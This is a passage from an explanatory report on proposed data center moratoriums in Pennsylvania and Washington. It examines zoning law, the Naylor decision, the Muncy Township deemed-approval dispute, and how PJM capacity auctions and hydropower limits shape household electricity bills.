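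The coalition consistently asks for three years, but reports differ on which data centers and expansions the halt would cover. The version limited to large data centers is probably closest to what Front and Centered intends. Its July report suggested a moratorium on hyperscale development, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State’s Data Centers Are Located in Environmental Justice Areas*.

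If so, legislators will need to choose a threshold. House Bill 2515, the regulation bill that failed in March, covered data centers that use more than 20 MW, according to DWT's *Washington Legislature Punts Comprehensive Data Center Legislation to Next Year* (2026). Seattle uses nearly the same threshold, so 20 MW is the obvious candidate. MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments in Washington, cites a July 2026 inventory of 29 operating large data centers and 10 planned ones. A moratorium would therefore affect far fewer projects in Washington than in Pennsylvania, though Amazon's plans have grown since that inventory.

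The coalition hasn't said publicly how the moratorium would treat pending applications. Washington law generally lets developers build under the rules in force when they filed a complete application, and Walla Walla County has already ruled that Amazon's application for three buildings is complete. If the moratorium covered only new applications, Amazon could probably go ahead with those three, but it would have to wait to build the other 13 at that site and the 21 possible ones in the Tri-Cities. With a clause like Pennsylvania's, all 37 might have to wait.

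Amazon could also file for more buildings before any law took effect. The legislative session runs from January 11 to late April (Santos, 2026, *Washington state sets its sights on data centers*), so the company has at least a few weeks and probably several months.

The remaining open questions are whether the moratorium would cover power plants and transmission lines, whether it would allow exemptions, and how it would be enforced. Supporters cite new gas pipelines and power plants among their reasons for wanting a pause, so they may well ask for a clause on energy infrastructure.

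### Would the freeze stop good projects along with bad ones?

The main objection to Muth's bill is that it does not distinguish harmful projects from sound ones. Houston Harbaugh's *Pennsylvania Doesn't Need a Data Center Moratorium*, from a law firm that represents property owners and developers, calls a statewide freeze a "blunt instrument". A data center that would strain one town's water supply might be ideal for an old industrial site two counties away that has spare capacity and no neighbors to disturb. Old mill sites often have heavy electrical service and access to water. Some have been off the tax rolls for decades, so a town may welcome any buyer who will clean one up. The firm would rather leave these decisions to the thousands of local governments that know their own land.

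The bill has no exemptions, so the firm is right that it would stop the project at the old mill along with the one that strained a town's water. A three-year delay might also end the mill project for good, since the company could build in Ohio instead.

The number of such projects is harder to determine. The firm describes the kind of site it has in mind but doesn't name a real proposal. In *State Sen. Katie Muth discusses her push to pause Pennsylvania’s data center frenzy*, an interview with the Philadelphia magazine Grid, Muth names two proposals in her district that are also on old, contaminated land. Residents object to both. One is a 1.9-million-square-foot data center planned for Pennhurst, a former state institution in East Vincent Township. Muth says it would come within about 420 feet of a long-term care home for veterans.

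Pennhurst shows that reusing an old site doesn't guarantee distance from neighbors. But it also supports the law firm's preference for local decisions, because the township's supervisors unanimously rejected the plan in May without a moratorium. The developer appealed, and court proceedings were due to begin on November 10, according to Spring-Ford Press' *Katie Muth Sees Deeper Problems Behind Pennsylvania's Data Center Boom* (2026).

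Campaigners reply that a project can be fine for the town but bad for the region. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* argues that connecting a data center to the grid in one city can raise customers' bills across the utility's territory, and often in other states. A local halt may also push the project into the next county, where the rules could be weaker. The township board that reviews the old mill can consider noise, traffic and building height, but it can't easily judge whether that campus and 20 others will together require a new power plant, or how much water they will take from a river that towns downstream also use.

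This is a good argument about electricity, although it also implies that a halt in one state would have limited effect. Pennsylvania shares its power market with 12 other states and Washington, D.C., so a halt in Pennsylvania would not stop new demand from Virginia or Ohio. The argument is weaker on water, at least in the eastern and central parts of the state, where townships do not decide alone. Two interstate commissions already review large withdrawals from the Delaware and Susquehanna river basins.

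The reply also supports statewide review more strongly than it supports a freeze. A state board could weigh each project's effect on the grid and approve the good ones. The case for a freeze depends on how much lasting harm developers could do while the state set up that review. It is reasonable to worry that the rules would arrive too late, given how many buildings are planned, though many of them may never go up even without a moratorium.

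AI Now Institute lists a narrower kind of pause, in which the utility AEP Ohio stopped connecting new data centers to its grid until July 2025. That deals with the shared grid directly and doesn't stop work on sites that need no new connection. Muth could also add a waiver for projects on cleaned-up industrial land that have enough power and water. Waivers invite lobbying, and Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium because it lacked an exception for one project. Still, a waiver with strict conditions would answer much of the law firm's objection while keeping the big campuses on farmland on hold.

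Critics of broad moratoriums also regard them as a strategic concession to China, DWT reports. The United States has about 74.5% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China has 14.1%, according to Epoch AI, a research group the firm cites. This objection is fairly weak against a moratorium in a single state, because most of the projects that Pennsylvania turned away would probably go to other states. It would be stronger if many states adopted moratoriums at once, as Food & Water Watch wants.

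### What Muth wants from the three years

Muth told Grid in May that the state should use the pause to update its regulations. Local governments were "scattered", she said, and were spending a lot of their resources looking for experts to analyze the applications. She hopes that by the end of the pause the state will have standards that minimize the human and economic harm of any new data centers, and she wants to avoid large clusters of them in the middle of communities.

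She has suggested what those standards might be. She called the customer protections in a regulatory bill the House passed in March "okay", but objected that the bill would still allow data centers to get about 90% of their power from fossil fuels. In October she told Spring-Ford Press that the state should regulate hyperscale data centers as industrial operations, not commercial ones, because that is what they are. When developers offer a town benefits, she wants protection for residents' health to come before money for parks.

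It's not clear that any hyperscale data center could meet her standards. She said she was "desperate" to find ways to reduce the harm, but didn't know how such a data center could exist without causing harm. Her allies at Food & Water Watch are more openly skeptical. Ginny Marcille-Kerslake, an organizer there, wrote in *Pa. lawmakers must pass a full moratorium on hyperscale data centers* (The Philadelphia Inquirer) that regulators should be deciding "if — not how" data centers can coexist with what Pennsylvanians need.

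The bill doesn't order a study, assign an agency to write new rules or set a deadline for them. If regulators did nothing for 36 months, developers could then apply under the same rules as before. This omission would be easy to fix, but it is probably the bill's biggest weakness, because campaigners defend the moratorium mainly as time to write better rules.

Muth told Grid that she chose three years knowing that other legislators might bargain it down. She did not base the figure on an estimate of how long the rules would take. She also said that a ban would be a "non-starter" in the legislature, so she did not propose one. A much shorter pause could defeat the purpose, though, because new state regulations in Pennsylvania often take two years or more. If the legislature cut the moratorium to one year, it would probably have to write the standards into the bill itself.

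## Why ask the state when cities and townships can act?

Pennsylvania's townships have very little power to pause data centers, and a developer who moves quickly can often get around it. Washington's cities and counties can adopt a moratorium in a single meeting, but they don't have to, and Walla Walla County's commissioners have shown no sign of doing so. Campaigners in Pennsylvania therefore need the legislature because only it can authorize a true moratorium, while those in Washington need theirs because it could impose one where local officials won't.

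### Pennsylvania municipalities have to allow data centers somewhere

Any Pennsylvania municipality that has zoning must allow every lawful use of land somewhere within its borders. Houston Harbaugh traces the rule through state court decisions from 1967 to 1985, which dealt with older uses such as quarries and apartments. A township can confine data centers to an industrial zone and limit their noise or height, but it can't exclude them or set conditions so strict that nobody could build one.

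A township that breaks the rule can lose control over where a data center goes. If its zoning doesn't provide for data centers anywhere, a developer who owns land in a residential zone can challenge the zoning in a legal proceeding. A developer who wins can generally build on that land, according to *Data Centers and Gas-Fired Power Plants*, an article for local officials by Meyer and Kohut, two staff members of the environmental group PennFuture. Many zoning ordinances don't mention data centers, so a lot of townships are exposed to such challenges.

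East Vincent Township, where the developer of the Pennhurst site is appealing a rejection, has run into this rule twice. In December 2025, officials dropped a proposed ordinance with restrictions such as height limits and buffers after the township's lawyer warned that it could lead to a challenge, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The developer's attorney had said that the restrictions looked reasonable individually but together would prevent the project. After the supervisors rejected the plan in May, an attorney for the developer argued that the township had failed in its legal duty to provide zoning for data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

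Municipalities that zone jointly can share the obligation, so that only one of them has to provide for data centers on behalf of the group. The lawyer for Lycoming County's planning commission explained this at a meeting covered by Crossley (2026) in *Data center talks dominate Lycoming County Planning Commission meeting*.

### Why a township can't simply call a halt

The obstacle to a local moratorium in Pennsylvania is the state Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam*. In July 1995, Hellam Township in York County stopped most new residential development for a year while it rewrote its rules, later adding two months. Irvin Naylor and two other landowners submitted plans about two weeks before the new rules took effect. The zoning officer rejected the plans, and the landowners sued.

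Two lower courts sided with the township, reasoning that the power to plan development includes the power to pause it. The Supreme Court reversed. Townships have only the powers that the legislature gives them, expressly or by necessary implication, and the court held that suspending development is a separate power from regulating it. One justice dissented, finding the power implied in the planning code's broad purposes.

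The trial court had found Hellam's moratorium reasonable in length and free of discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still struck it down. The justices said in a footnote that the length of a moratorium had no bearing on whether the township had the power to impose one, so a shorter moratorium would have failed too.

The court also considered the worry that developers will rush to file plans before new rules take effect. It repeated what it had said in a 1949 case, that this argument had some merit but should be made to the legislature, which could authorize temporary pauses "with proper safeguards." So *Naylor* does not prevent the state legislature from passing a moratorium, such as the three-year one in Senate Bill 1359. A permanent statewide ban would be legally riskier, because the rule against excluding lawful uses rests partly on constitutional property rights.

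Townships have a narrower defense against a rush to file. They can refuse a building permit if a zoning change that would forbid the building is already pending and public. But the court noted that this doctrine does not apply to subdivision and land development plans, which officials must judge by the rules in force on the day of filing. A large data center needs a land development plan, so it probably doesn't help townships much.

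### The 180-day pause that Pennsylvania does allow

The planning code gives municipalities one lawful way to buy time, the municipal curative amendment. It works like this:

1. The governing body votes to declare its own zoning invalid because the zoning fails to provide for data centers.
2. Within 30 days, it passes a resolution that identifies the defect and starts work on a repair.
3. Planners draft an amendment, and the local and county planning commissions review it.
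4. The governing body holds a public hearing and adopts the amendment, no more than 180 days after the declaration.

During those 180 days, the municipality doesn't have to hear a challenge based on the same defect. Meyer and Kohut warn that a municipality can't start the procedure once a developer has filed a challenge, and can use it only once every three years. The procedure also doesn't help a municipality that has no zoning to repair. Ten of Franklin County's 22 municipalities have no zoning, according to the county's *Data Center Ordinance*.

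Where the zoning doesn't mention data centers, the procedure mostly halts new applications, since a developer has no obvious route to approval except a challenge. A developer who finds another route in the existing rules can probably still apply, though campaigners and news reports usually describe the procedure as a halt to all new data center applications.

Hazle Township, in Luzerne County, started the procedure with a unanimous vote on June 8, 2026, with help from Food & Water Watch. The previous fall, the township had denied Project Hazelnut, a planned Amazon campus of 15 data centers on 1,300 acres. Less than two weeks before the June vote, a judge rejected the developer's attempt to appeal, according to Food & Water Watch's *Hazle Township, PA Pauses Data Center Development for Six Months* (2026). The state had already issued permits to clear forest and begin construction at the site,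 so the township's denial was a serious obstacle.

This ordinary denial, not the pause, held up Project Hazelnut. The pause gave Hazle time to write rules before the next application arrived. The 180 days ran out in early December, and the township can't use the procedure again until about 2029. Its new rules must still allow data centers somewhere.

The procedure comes too late for some places. East Whiteland Township, in Chester County, began it at the end of March, largely because of anger over one project, but the pause covered only new applications (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In June a judge denied two appeals against approvals for a 1.5-million-square-foot data center there (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

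### Muncy Township's nine-month moratorium

Supervisors in Muncy Township, Lycoming County, tried a plain moratorium instead. On April 28, 2026, they passed a resolution to stop accepting or processing data center applications for nine months, or until the township had zoning rules for them, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Muncy Township passes 9-month moratorium on data centers* (2026). Some later reports say six months. The supervisors also decided that no plan of any kind would count as filed until the township's part-time secretary had accepted it. The secretary's listed office hours totaled nine a week, and delivery by mail or courier didn't count.

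Under *Naylor*, this moratorium is almost certainly invalid. It was shorter than Hellam's, but the length doesn't matter, and the supervisors apparently did not declare their zoning defective until July. No court has ruled on the moratorium itself. Not all local governments treat the matter as settled by *Naylor*. Franklin County tells residents that it cannot enact a moratorium, while Montour County adopted a 180-day moratorium in November 2025, according to the inventory *Pennsylvania Moratoria*.

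The moratorium also failed to stop the developer, Danko Holdings. The township's solicitor, Joseph Orso, said that Danko had read the agenda for the April 28 meeting and rushed to file before the vote (Crossley, 2026, *Muncy Township solicitor believes data center developer skipped step in process*). Danko applied for a conditional use, which a township grants or refuses after a public hearing. The planning code gives the township 60 days to hold the hearing. Muncy held none, and in July Danko published a notice claiming that it had won approval by default (Crossley, 2026, *Legal notice claims deemed approval for Muncy Township data center*).

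It isn't clear whether the supervisors let the deadline pass because they trusted the moratorium. Some officials denied having received a valid application. But an invalid moratorium doesn't pause the deadline, so a township that relies on one may lose its chance to hold a hearing and attach conditions. Orso said the developer wanted to avoid conditions such as limits on noise.

Muncy then began following the lawful procedure and scheduled a vote on its new rules for December 9. The developer is fighting in court to build without following those rules. Orso told Crossley (2026), in *Muncy Township Solicitor working on legal challenge to data center tactic*, that a default approval doesn't let the developer start construction, because it still needs a land development plan and half the project is in a neighboring township.

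Two neighbors of the site have appealed the default approval, and a county judge recently let their case proceed, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data center’s ‘deemed approval’ can move* (2026). In a separate case, residents, the township and Maya van Rossum's environmental group are asking Commonwealth Court to strike down default approvals altogether. They argue that approval without a hearing violates due process and the state constitution's right to clean air and pure water.

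According to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Solicitor assures residents data center legal battle could go on for years* (2026), Orso expects that case to take about five years. He told residents that, with the state's new approval requirements as well, he didn't foresee a data center in the township within ten years. He was trying to calm worried people, so his estimate may be optimistic. If the case takes five years and holds up construction throughout, it will delay this data center longer than Muth's three-year moratorium would. But the township could also lose, and end up with a data center it had no chance to set conditions for.

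### Two bills to give municipalities more time

The *Naylor* court left it to the legislature to authorize local moratoriums, and two bills in the last session would have done so for data centers. Representative Paul Friel, a Democrat, introduced House Bill 2496, and Senator Jarrett Coleman, a Republican, introduced Senate Bill 1345. *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Skip Over Data Center Moratorium Proposals and Tax Breaks* (Larkin, 2026) reported that lawmakers passed over the moratorium proposals in July. The table compares the two bills with current law.

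| | Longest pause | What the municipality must do | Applications filed before the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Municipal curative amendment (current law) | 180 days, once every three years | Declare its own zoning invalid | A challenge filed first blocks the procedure |
| House Bill 2496 | 180 days | Pass a resolution at a public meeting | The pause covers those filed after public notice of the meeting |
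| Senate Bill 1345 | 18 months | Hold a hearing, make written findings and pass an ordinance | The pause covers those still without approval, according to the sponsor |

Under House Bill 2496, an application filed during the pause would count as received the day after the pause ended, and the new rules would apply to it, according to MeriTalk. The developer couldn't get a default approval by waiting. The published summaries of the bill list no size threshold, so a township could apparently pause small data centers too.

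Senate Bill 1345 would cover only data centers with a computing load of at least 25 MW. A municipality would have to study matters such as water, wastewater, the grid and public safety, and make reasonable progress on the studies. It would also have to consult county planners and offer hardship waivers, and it couldn't disturb approvals it had already given. These conditions are close to the "safeguards" the Supreme Court had in mind. Senator Jarrett Coleman's *Coleman, Walsh Seek to Combat Data Center Spread* (2026) describes a pause on "both unapproved and new" applications, while the Pennsylvania Senate Local Government Committee's *Senate Committee Advances Bipartisan Legislation Empowering Pennsylvania Municipalities on Data Center Decisions* mentions only new ones.

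That difference would matter in a case like Muncy's. Danko's legal notice dates its application to April 28, the day of the vote. House Bill 2496 would have covered that application, because the public already had notice of the meeting. But the Sun-Gazette also learned of an initial filing on April 22, which the bill might not have covered if the notice came after that filing. Coleman's version would have covered both if the data center was large enough.

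In Food & Water Watch's *PA Senate Committee to Hear Weak Data Center Bill* (2026), organizer Ginny Marcille-Kerslake called Friel's bill a "performative baby-step" that distracted from Muth's moratorium. The group said that communities with zoning can already pause data centers for six months, and that scores of them had proposed or passed curative amendments. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents developers, also thinks the existing procedure works. It concludes that Pennsylvania needs no new law, while Food & Water Watch wants a much stronger one.

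Friel had made his case before that criticism appeared. In Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Pa. House passes Friel bill to create 'pause button'*, he called the existing procedure insufficient. According to the release, a municipality must declare its own zoning invalid, can use the procedure only once every three years, and can lose access to it if a developer files first. Friel said local governments needed tools to prevent a "race to file." Hall (2026), in *Pa. House passes data center 'pause' along with Shapiro's plan*, reports that he also told the House that many rural municipalities have no zoning. The House passed the bill 201 to 1.

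Friel is right that his bill would add something, since Muncy had the kind of race he described and the township didn't do well. But as Food & Water Watch points out, the bill would not give most communities with zoning a longer pause than they can get now, and it would leave in place the rule against excluding data centers. Six months is also a short time for a small place with many applications, and Hall reports that one borough in Lackawanna County has 16.

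More time wouldn't give a township more authority over the largest problems, either. Meyer and Kohut note that municipalities cannot regulate when a data center connects to the grid, how much electricity it uses or what the electricity costs. Even their power to enforce noise limits is modest. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Muncy Township holds data center ordinance hearing* (2026) reports that Muncy's draft rules carry a fine of $1,000 a day, the most state law allows, and that one resident told the supervisors this would be like a quarter to the developer. A full year of daily fines would total $365,000.

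### Washington's cities and counties already have the power

Washington's legislature, unlike Pennsylvania's, has expressly authorized local moratoriums. One statute covers cities and counties that plan under the state's Growth Management Act, and a similar one covers most smaller cities. A local government can adopt a moratorium without an advance hearing, as long as it holds one within 60 days. The moratorium can last six months, or up to a year if the government draws up a work plan for the studies it needs. The government can renew it for six months at a time, with a new hearing and new findings before each renewal.

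A council that can pass a moratorium before holding a hearing can more easily prevent developers from rushing to file applications first, but it still has to act quickly. Seattle's council voted about two months after word of the proposed data centers got out, which gave two projects time to file.

Seattle's one-year moratorium, Ordinance 127447, covers data centers above about 20 MW that mainly store and process digital data and need an uninterruptible power supply. The council could extend it by six months, according to the Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. Councilmember Eddie Lin, the moratorium's main sponsor, said the city could keep supporting smaller facilities that serve 911 call centers, hospitals and universities.

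State law requires a work plan for a one-year moratorium. In a companion resolution, the council told city departments to analyze how data centers affect the electrical grid, water use, utility rates, land use, jobs and public health. Muth's bill, by contrast, doesn't order any study. The proposals that prompted the council's vote would have drawn up to 369 MW. Two of the four companies behind them had withdrawn by May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

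Washington's local governments had used these statutes before. *Washington Moratoria* (2026), an inventory compiled in April, lists ten measures from 2018, when cheap hydropower was attracting cryptocurrency miners. Cheney, a small city near Spokane, passed one of them in April 2018 because its city-owned utility might have to serve new customers that each needed more than 1 MW. The measure stopped applications for new or expanded mining operations for six months and apparently lapsed without an extension.

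Cheney's moratorium is a good precedent for the procedure, but it covered only cryptocurrency mining. Moses Lake's was closer to today's moratoriums because it also covered server farms and data centers. It lasted up to a year and did not affect operations with proper permits. Moses Lake then replaced it with permanent rules, as did at least four other places on the list, including Wenatchee and East Wenatchee. This is some evidence that a local pause can lead to regulation, as its supporters say it will, though these places were dealing with much smaller projects.

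### Why Washington's campaigners still want a state law

A local moratorium applies only where local officials want one. Seattle's council voted unanimously for one, but Amazon plans its two campuses on the other side of the state. If Walla Walla County's commissioners don't change their minds, a state law is probably the opponents' best chance of a pause, apart from the courts.

The same fact is the best argument against a state law. Walla Walla County's voters elected those commissioners, and a statewide moratorium would overrule them on a question Washington has so far left to local governments. Campaigners can reply that a campus of perhaps 1,200 MW affects people well outside the county, who can't vote there.

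Guillermo Rogel of Front and Centered wants a state law to replace the patchwork of local moratoriums. Each has its own expiry date, and a city with a one-year moratorium would need four renewals, each with a hearing, to reach the three years the coalition is asking for. Seattle's moratorium expires in June 2027 unless the council extends it. The next legislative session ends in late April, so a state law passed in that session could take over before Seattle's expires.

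Campaigners also worry that a company stopped in one county will build in the next. The evidence for this is thin, but in 2018, during the moratoriums around Wenatchee, Salcido Enterprises moved a planned $100 million bitcoin expansion out of Washington, according to *Washington Moratoria*. A statewide moratorium would stop companies from moving between Washington counties, but not from going to Oregon, where Amazon already has data centers just across the border.

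## Do data centers raise other customers' electricity bills?

Data centers almost certainly raise other customers' bills in Pennsylvania, mostly through the regional auction that pays power plants to be available. Estimates from the auction's independent monitor imply that data centers will raise a typical household's costs by up to about $90 in the year from June 2028. Most of the data centers counted in that figure don't exist yet. Washington has no such auction, and whether households there pay more depends mainly on what each utility charges the data centers it serves.

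### How one auction sets the price for 13 states

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and power markets in 13 states, including Pennsylvania, and Washington, D.C. It needs enough power plants for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so it holds capacity auctions, in which it pays plants to be available in a future year. The plants earn separate payments for the electricity they generate. An auction works roughly like this:

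1. PJM forecasts the peak demand for that year and adds a reserve.
2. Owners of power plants offer capacity, each at their own price. Large customers can also offer to cut their use when asked.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and continues until it has enough.
4. The last offer PJM needs sets the price, and everyone whose offer it accepted receives that price.
5. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay the bill and pass it on to their customers.

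Because of the fourth step, a small rise in demand can cause a very large rise in cost. Suppose owners offer 90 MW at $30 per MW per day and another 20 MW at $300. If PJM needs 90 MW, it pays $30 for each, or $2,700 a day. If it needs 100 MW, it pays $300 for all of them, or $30,000 a day. Demand has grown by 11% and the cost has grown elevenfold. (The real auction is less abrupt, because PJM buys somewhat less as the price rises.)

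The extra 10 MW of demand has the same effect on this price whether it comes from homes or a data center, and whichever of the 13 states it is in. The price can differ between areas when power lines can't carry enough electricity from one to another, but in the latest auction it was the same everywhere.

### What the price means for a household

A household's share depends on how much power it uses when the whole grid is near its peak. The yearly cost in dollars is that usage in kilowatts (kW, thousands of watts) times the auction price times 365, divided by 1,000. A household using 2 kW at those times has a share of about $22 a year if the price is $30 per MW-day, and $219 if it is $300.

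The table uses prices from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Year (June to May) | Auction price per MW-day | Yearly cost at 2 kW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | $120 |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | $37 |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $21 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $197 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $240 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $243 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $237 |

The increase looks larger when measured from 2024/25, the usual starting point, because that year had the lowest price in more than a decade of auctions. The Joint Consumer Advocates (2026), a group that includes Pennsylvania's official advocate for ratepayers, accurately cite a rise of about 833% in a single year from that low. The average price for the seven years up to 2024/25 was about $85, which would cost this household $62 a year. Measured from that average, the latest price adds about $175 a year instead of $216.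 The increase was also smaller in parts of eastern Pennsylvania, which paid more than the regional price in some of the earlier years.

A cap that PJM adopted after an agreement with Governor Shapiro held down the last three prices. PJM reran the latest auction without the cap and got a price of $554.72 for most of the region, or $405 a year for the same household. PJM cautions that owners might have made different offers without the cap.

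Real bills won't match the table exactly. A small apartment may use less than 1 kW at the peak, and a large air-conditioned house may use 4 kW or more. PJM also applies a conversion factor of about 0.94 for 2028/29 to work out how much capacity a given peak requires, which would lower the $237 to $223. PJM (2026) says the $16.4 billion value of the latest auction is not what customers will pay, because many suppliers own power plants or buy under long contracts.

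Capacity is also only one part of a bill, alongside the electricity itself and the wires that deliver it. Power bills in PJM's territory have gone up by about 20%, according to Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis. The capacity price has risen elevenfold since 2024/25, but bills have risen much less because they include these other charges.

Auction prices reach bills after a delay. Customers are now paying the 2026/27 price, and Utility Dive's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026) forecasts little change when the latest price takes effect in June 2028.

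### How much of the increase comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the company that independently monitors PJM's markets, estimates that the latest capacity auction would have cost $6.3 billion (38%) less without data centers in the forecast (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over the last four auctions, the estimated difference is $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46%, according to BTW Media.

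For the household in the table, 38% of $237 is about $90 a year. This is probably somewhat too high, because part of the $6.3 billion pays for extra capacity that the data centers would use, and they will pay for that part themselves if they open. But the estimate is calculated with the price cap in place, and without the cap the data centers' effect would have been larger.

Most of this money is for data centers that have not been built yet. In the previous auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including about $6.2 billion to unbuilt ones, Utility Dive reported in January. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) summarizes the same finding as a 61% price increase from speculative data centers. The two figures agree, since $6.2 billion was 38% of the total cost and increased the remaining cost by 61%. But the association's headline wrongly attributes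 $47 billion over three years to unbuilt data centers. That was the entire cost of the three auctions, and the monitor's figure was $21.3 billion.

PJM's forecast includes unbuilt data centers because utilities tell PJM which large new customers they expect. A developer planning one data center can ask several utilities for power, and a utility may not know which requests are serious. Exelon, which owns the Philadelphia utility PECO, cut its list of "high probability" projects from 18,000 MW to 11,000 MW between the end of 2025 and July 2026. In *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter to PJM's board, Maryland's ratepayer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, cites the cut as a sign that the forecast may be too high. Exelon's list isn't the same as PJM's forecast, so any error in the forecast could be smaller than the cut.

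If a data center never opens, other customers pay for the capacity bought to serve it. PJM can sell some of the surplus in later adjustment auctions, but perhaps at a much lower price.

This problem led to a dispute over the auction for 2029/30. PJM is vetting large projects more strictly for its next forecast, but it usually finishes the forecast in February and scheduled the auction for December. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked for a delay. PJM refused. On November 27, advocates from five states, including Pennsylvania, took the request to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves PJM's rules. They also want a separate auction for data centers, so that data center companies pay for the capacity they need.

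PJM replied that uncertainty about data centers is like the other uncertainties in any forecast, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). That is hard to accept when one company can drop 7,000 MW of likely projects in seven months. PJM's board added that leaving data centers out of the forecast could make the grid less reliable. This argument is stronger, because some of these data centers will open and need power.

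FERC had not ruled by December 7, two days before bidding was due to open (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). The price must fall between $181.91 and $337.83, so the household in the table will owe between $133 and $247 for that year. This household could save at most $114, even if PJM removed every data center from the forecast.

### Is PJM's auction to blame instead?

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, argue that the main cause of higher bills is how PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both SemiAnalysis and the ratepayer advocates have a stake in the issue. SemiAnalysis sells energy data to clients, including data on power for data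 centers.

PJM's figures partly support this view. The price first jumped in the 2025/26 auction, when PJM also changed how it measures the capacity a plant can reliably provide. The capacity it bought fell by almost 12,000 MW from the year before, even though a large part of Virginia had just joined the auction. PJM attributes part of the decline to the new method, so some of the first price jump would have happened without any data centers.

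The two explanations are compatible. The monitor estimates how much data centers add to prices under PJM's current rules, while SemiAnalysis considers what prices would have been under better rules. With those rules, the same data centers might have raised prices by much less. But households pay under the current rules, so the monitor's estimate is more relevant to their bills.

### A shortage that higher prices haven't fixed

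High capacity prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but so far they have attracted few. The latest auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones. PJM ended up 6,831 MW short of its target, compared with about 6,500 MW in the previous auction and, according to Utility Dive, only about 210 MW in the one before that.

PJM aims for enough capacity that it would run short about one day in ten years, which it thinks requires a reserve of 20% above peak demand. For 2028/29 it has 14.7%. A heat wave or a few broken plants would therefore be more dangerous, though blackouts aren't certain. PJM blames the earlier shortfall on surging data center demand and supply chain problems.

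Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than the capped price to make money, so the cap protects customers now but may prolong the shortage. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey, cites the uncertain growth of data centers and possible changes to PJM's rules as other reasons for investors to hesitate. An owner who builds for data centers that never arrive could be left with a plant nobody needs. Independent power producers say that they have proposed tens of thousands of megawatts since prices jumped, but that permits and grid connections are holding them back.

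PJM's board wants data centers to bear more of the risk. Under its January "connect and manage" plan, a large new customer could connect without bringing new generation. In exchange, PJM could cut that customer's power before taking emergency measures that affect others. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* that the board moved ahead with the plan in July. The federal Energy Department had already let PJM curtail data centers and other large users during a heat wave in May, according to Energy Central.

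Cutting data centers off first would make blackouts less likely for everyone else. It would lower bills only if PJM also stopped buying capacity for those data centers. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wants PJM to stop buying capacity for data centers that bring no new supply. The market monitor similarly proposes that new data centers either bring their own generation or have PJM buy it for them separately through 15-year contracts.

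PJM also plans a one-time purchase of power from new plants, called the "backstop". It told FERC that data center demand could grow by 70,000 MW by 2038 and that the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Shapiro's rules on who pays are one attempt to protect them. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel objected that customers other than data centers could end up paying for the plants. In September, FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

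### Power lines are a separate cost

Senator Muth told the June rally that ordinary customers subsidize power lines built for data centers. The best evidence for this comes from Maryland, where the ratepayer advocate says new lines that mainly benefit data centers will cost the state's customers $1.6 billion over ten years. The advocate made this estimate in a legal complaint, and it doesn't cover Pennsylvania, but PJM's rules for dividing up these costs apply in both states.

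State regulators can decide how a utility divides its costs among homes, shops and data centers. They can't change the share of costs PJM assigns to the utility or move costs between states, as the Maryland Office of People's Counsel explains in *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*. Pennsylvania could therefore make its own data centers pay more and still have to help pay for power lines that serve data centers in Virginia.

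### Washington's risk is running out of cheap hydropower

Washington's utilities arrange their own power supply. Many belong to cities or counties, and much of their power comes from decades-old dams, which produce electricity for far less than most new sources. These dams can't increase their output to meet demand from new data centers. Once a utility has used up its cheap hydropower, it has to buy or build something more expensive, and the risk is that it spreads that cost across all its customers.

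Seattle shows how large the effect could be. The proposed data centers that led to the city's moratorium would have drawn up to 369 MW. Campaigners said this was a third of the city's electricity, which would put Seattle's average use at about 1,100 MW. Suppose, as an example, that the city's existing power costs $40 per megawatt-hour and new power costs $80. If the data centers ran at full load and Seattle City Light, the city's utility, charged everyone the average cost, the rate would rise from $40 to about $50. A home using 8 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $80 more. If the utility instead charged the data centers the full $80 for the new power, other customers would pay nothing extra for it.

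Drought can raise Seattle's electricity bills even without new data centers. After a dry 2023 left Seattle City Light short of hydropower, the utility had to buy expensive power on the market, and it added a 4% surcharge to bills in January 2024. Large customers that need power all year, such as data centers, would make the utility more exposed to the next drought, unless their contracts made them pay for replacement power.

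Federal law gives other customers some protection. The Bonneville Power Administration, which sells power from the federal dams on the Columbia River, can't offer its cheapest rate for a new facility that adds 10 MW or more of average demand in a year. A utility that relies on Bonneville has to serve such a facility with more expensive power, and can charge it more as a result. The rule doesn't cover power from dams that utilities own, and a company might stay below the limit by expanding in small steps.

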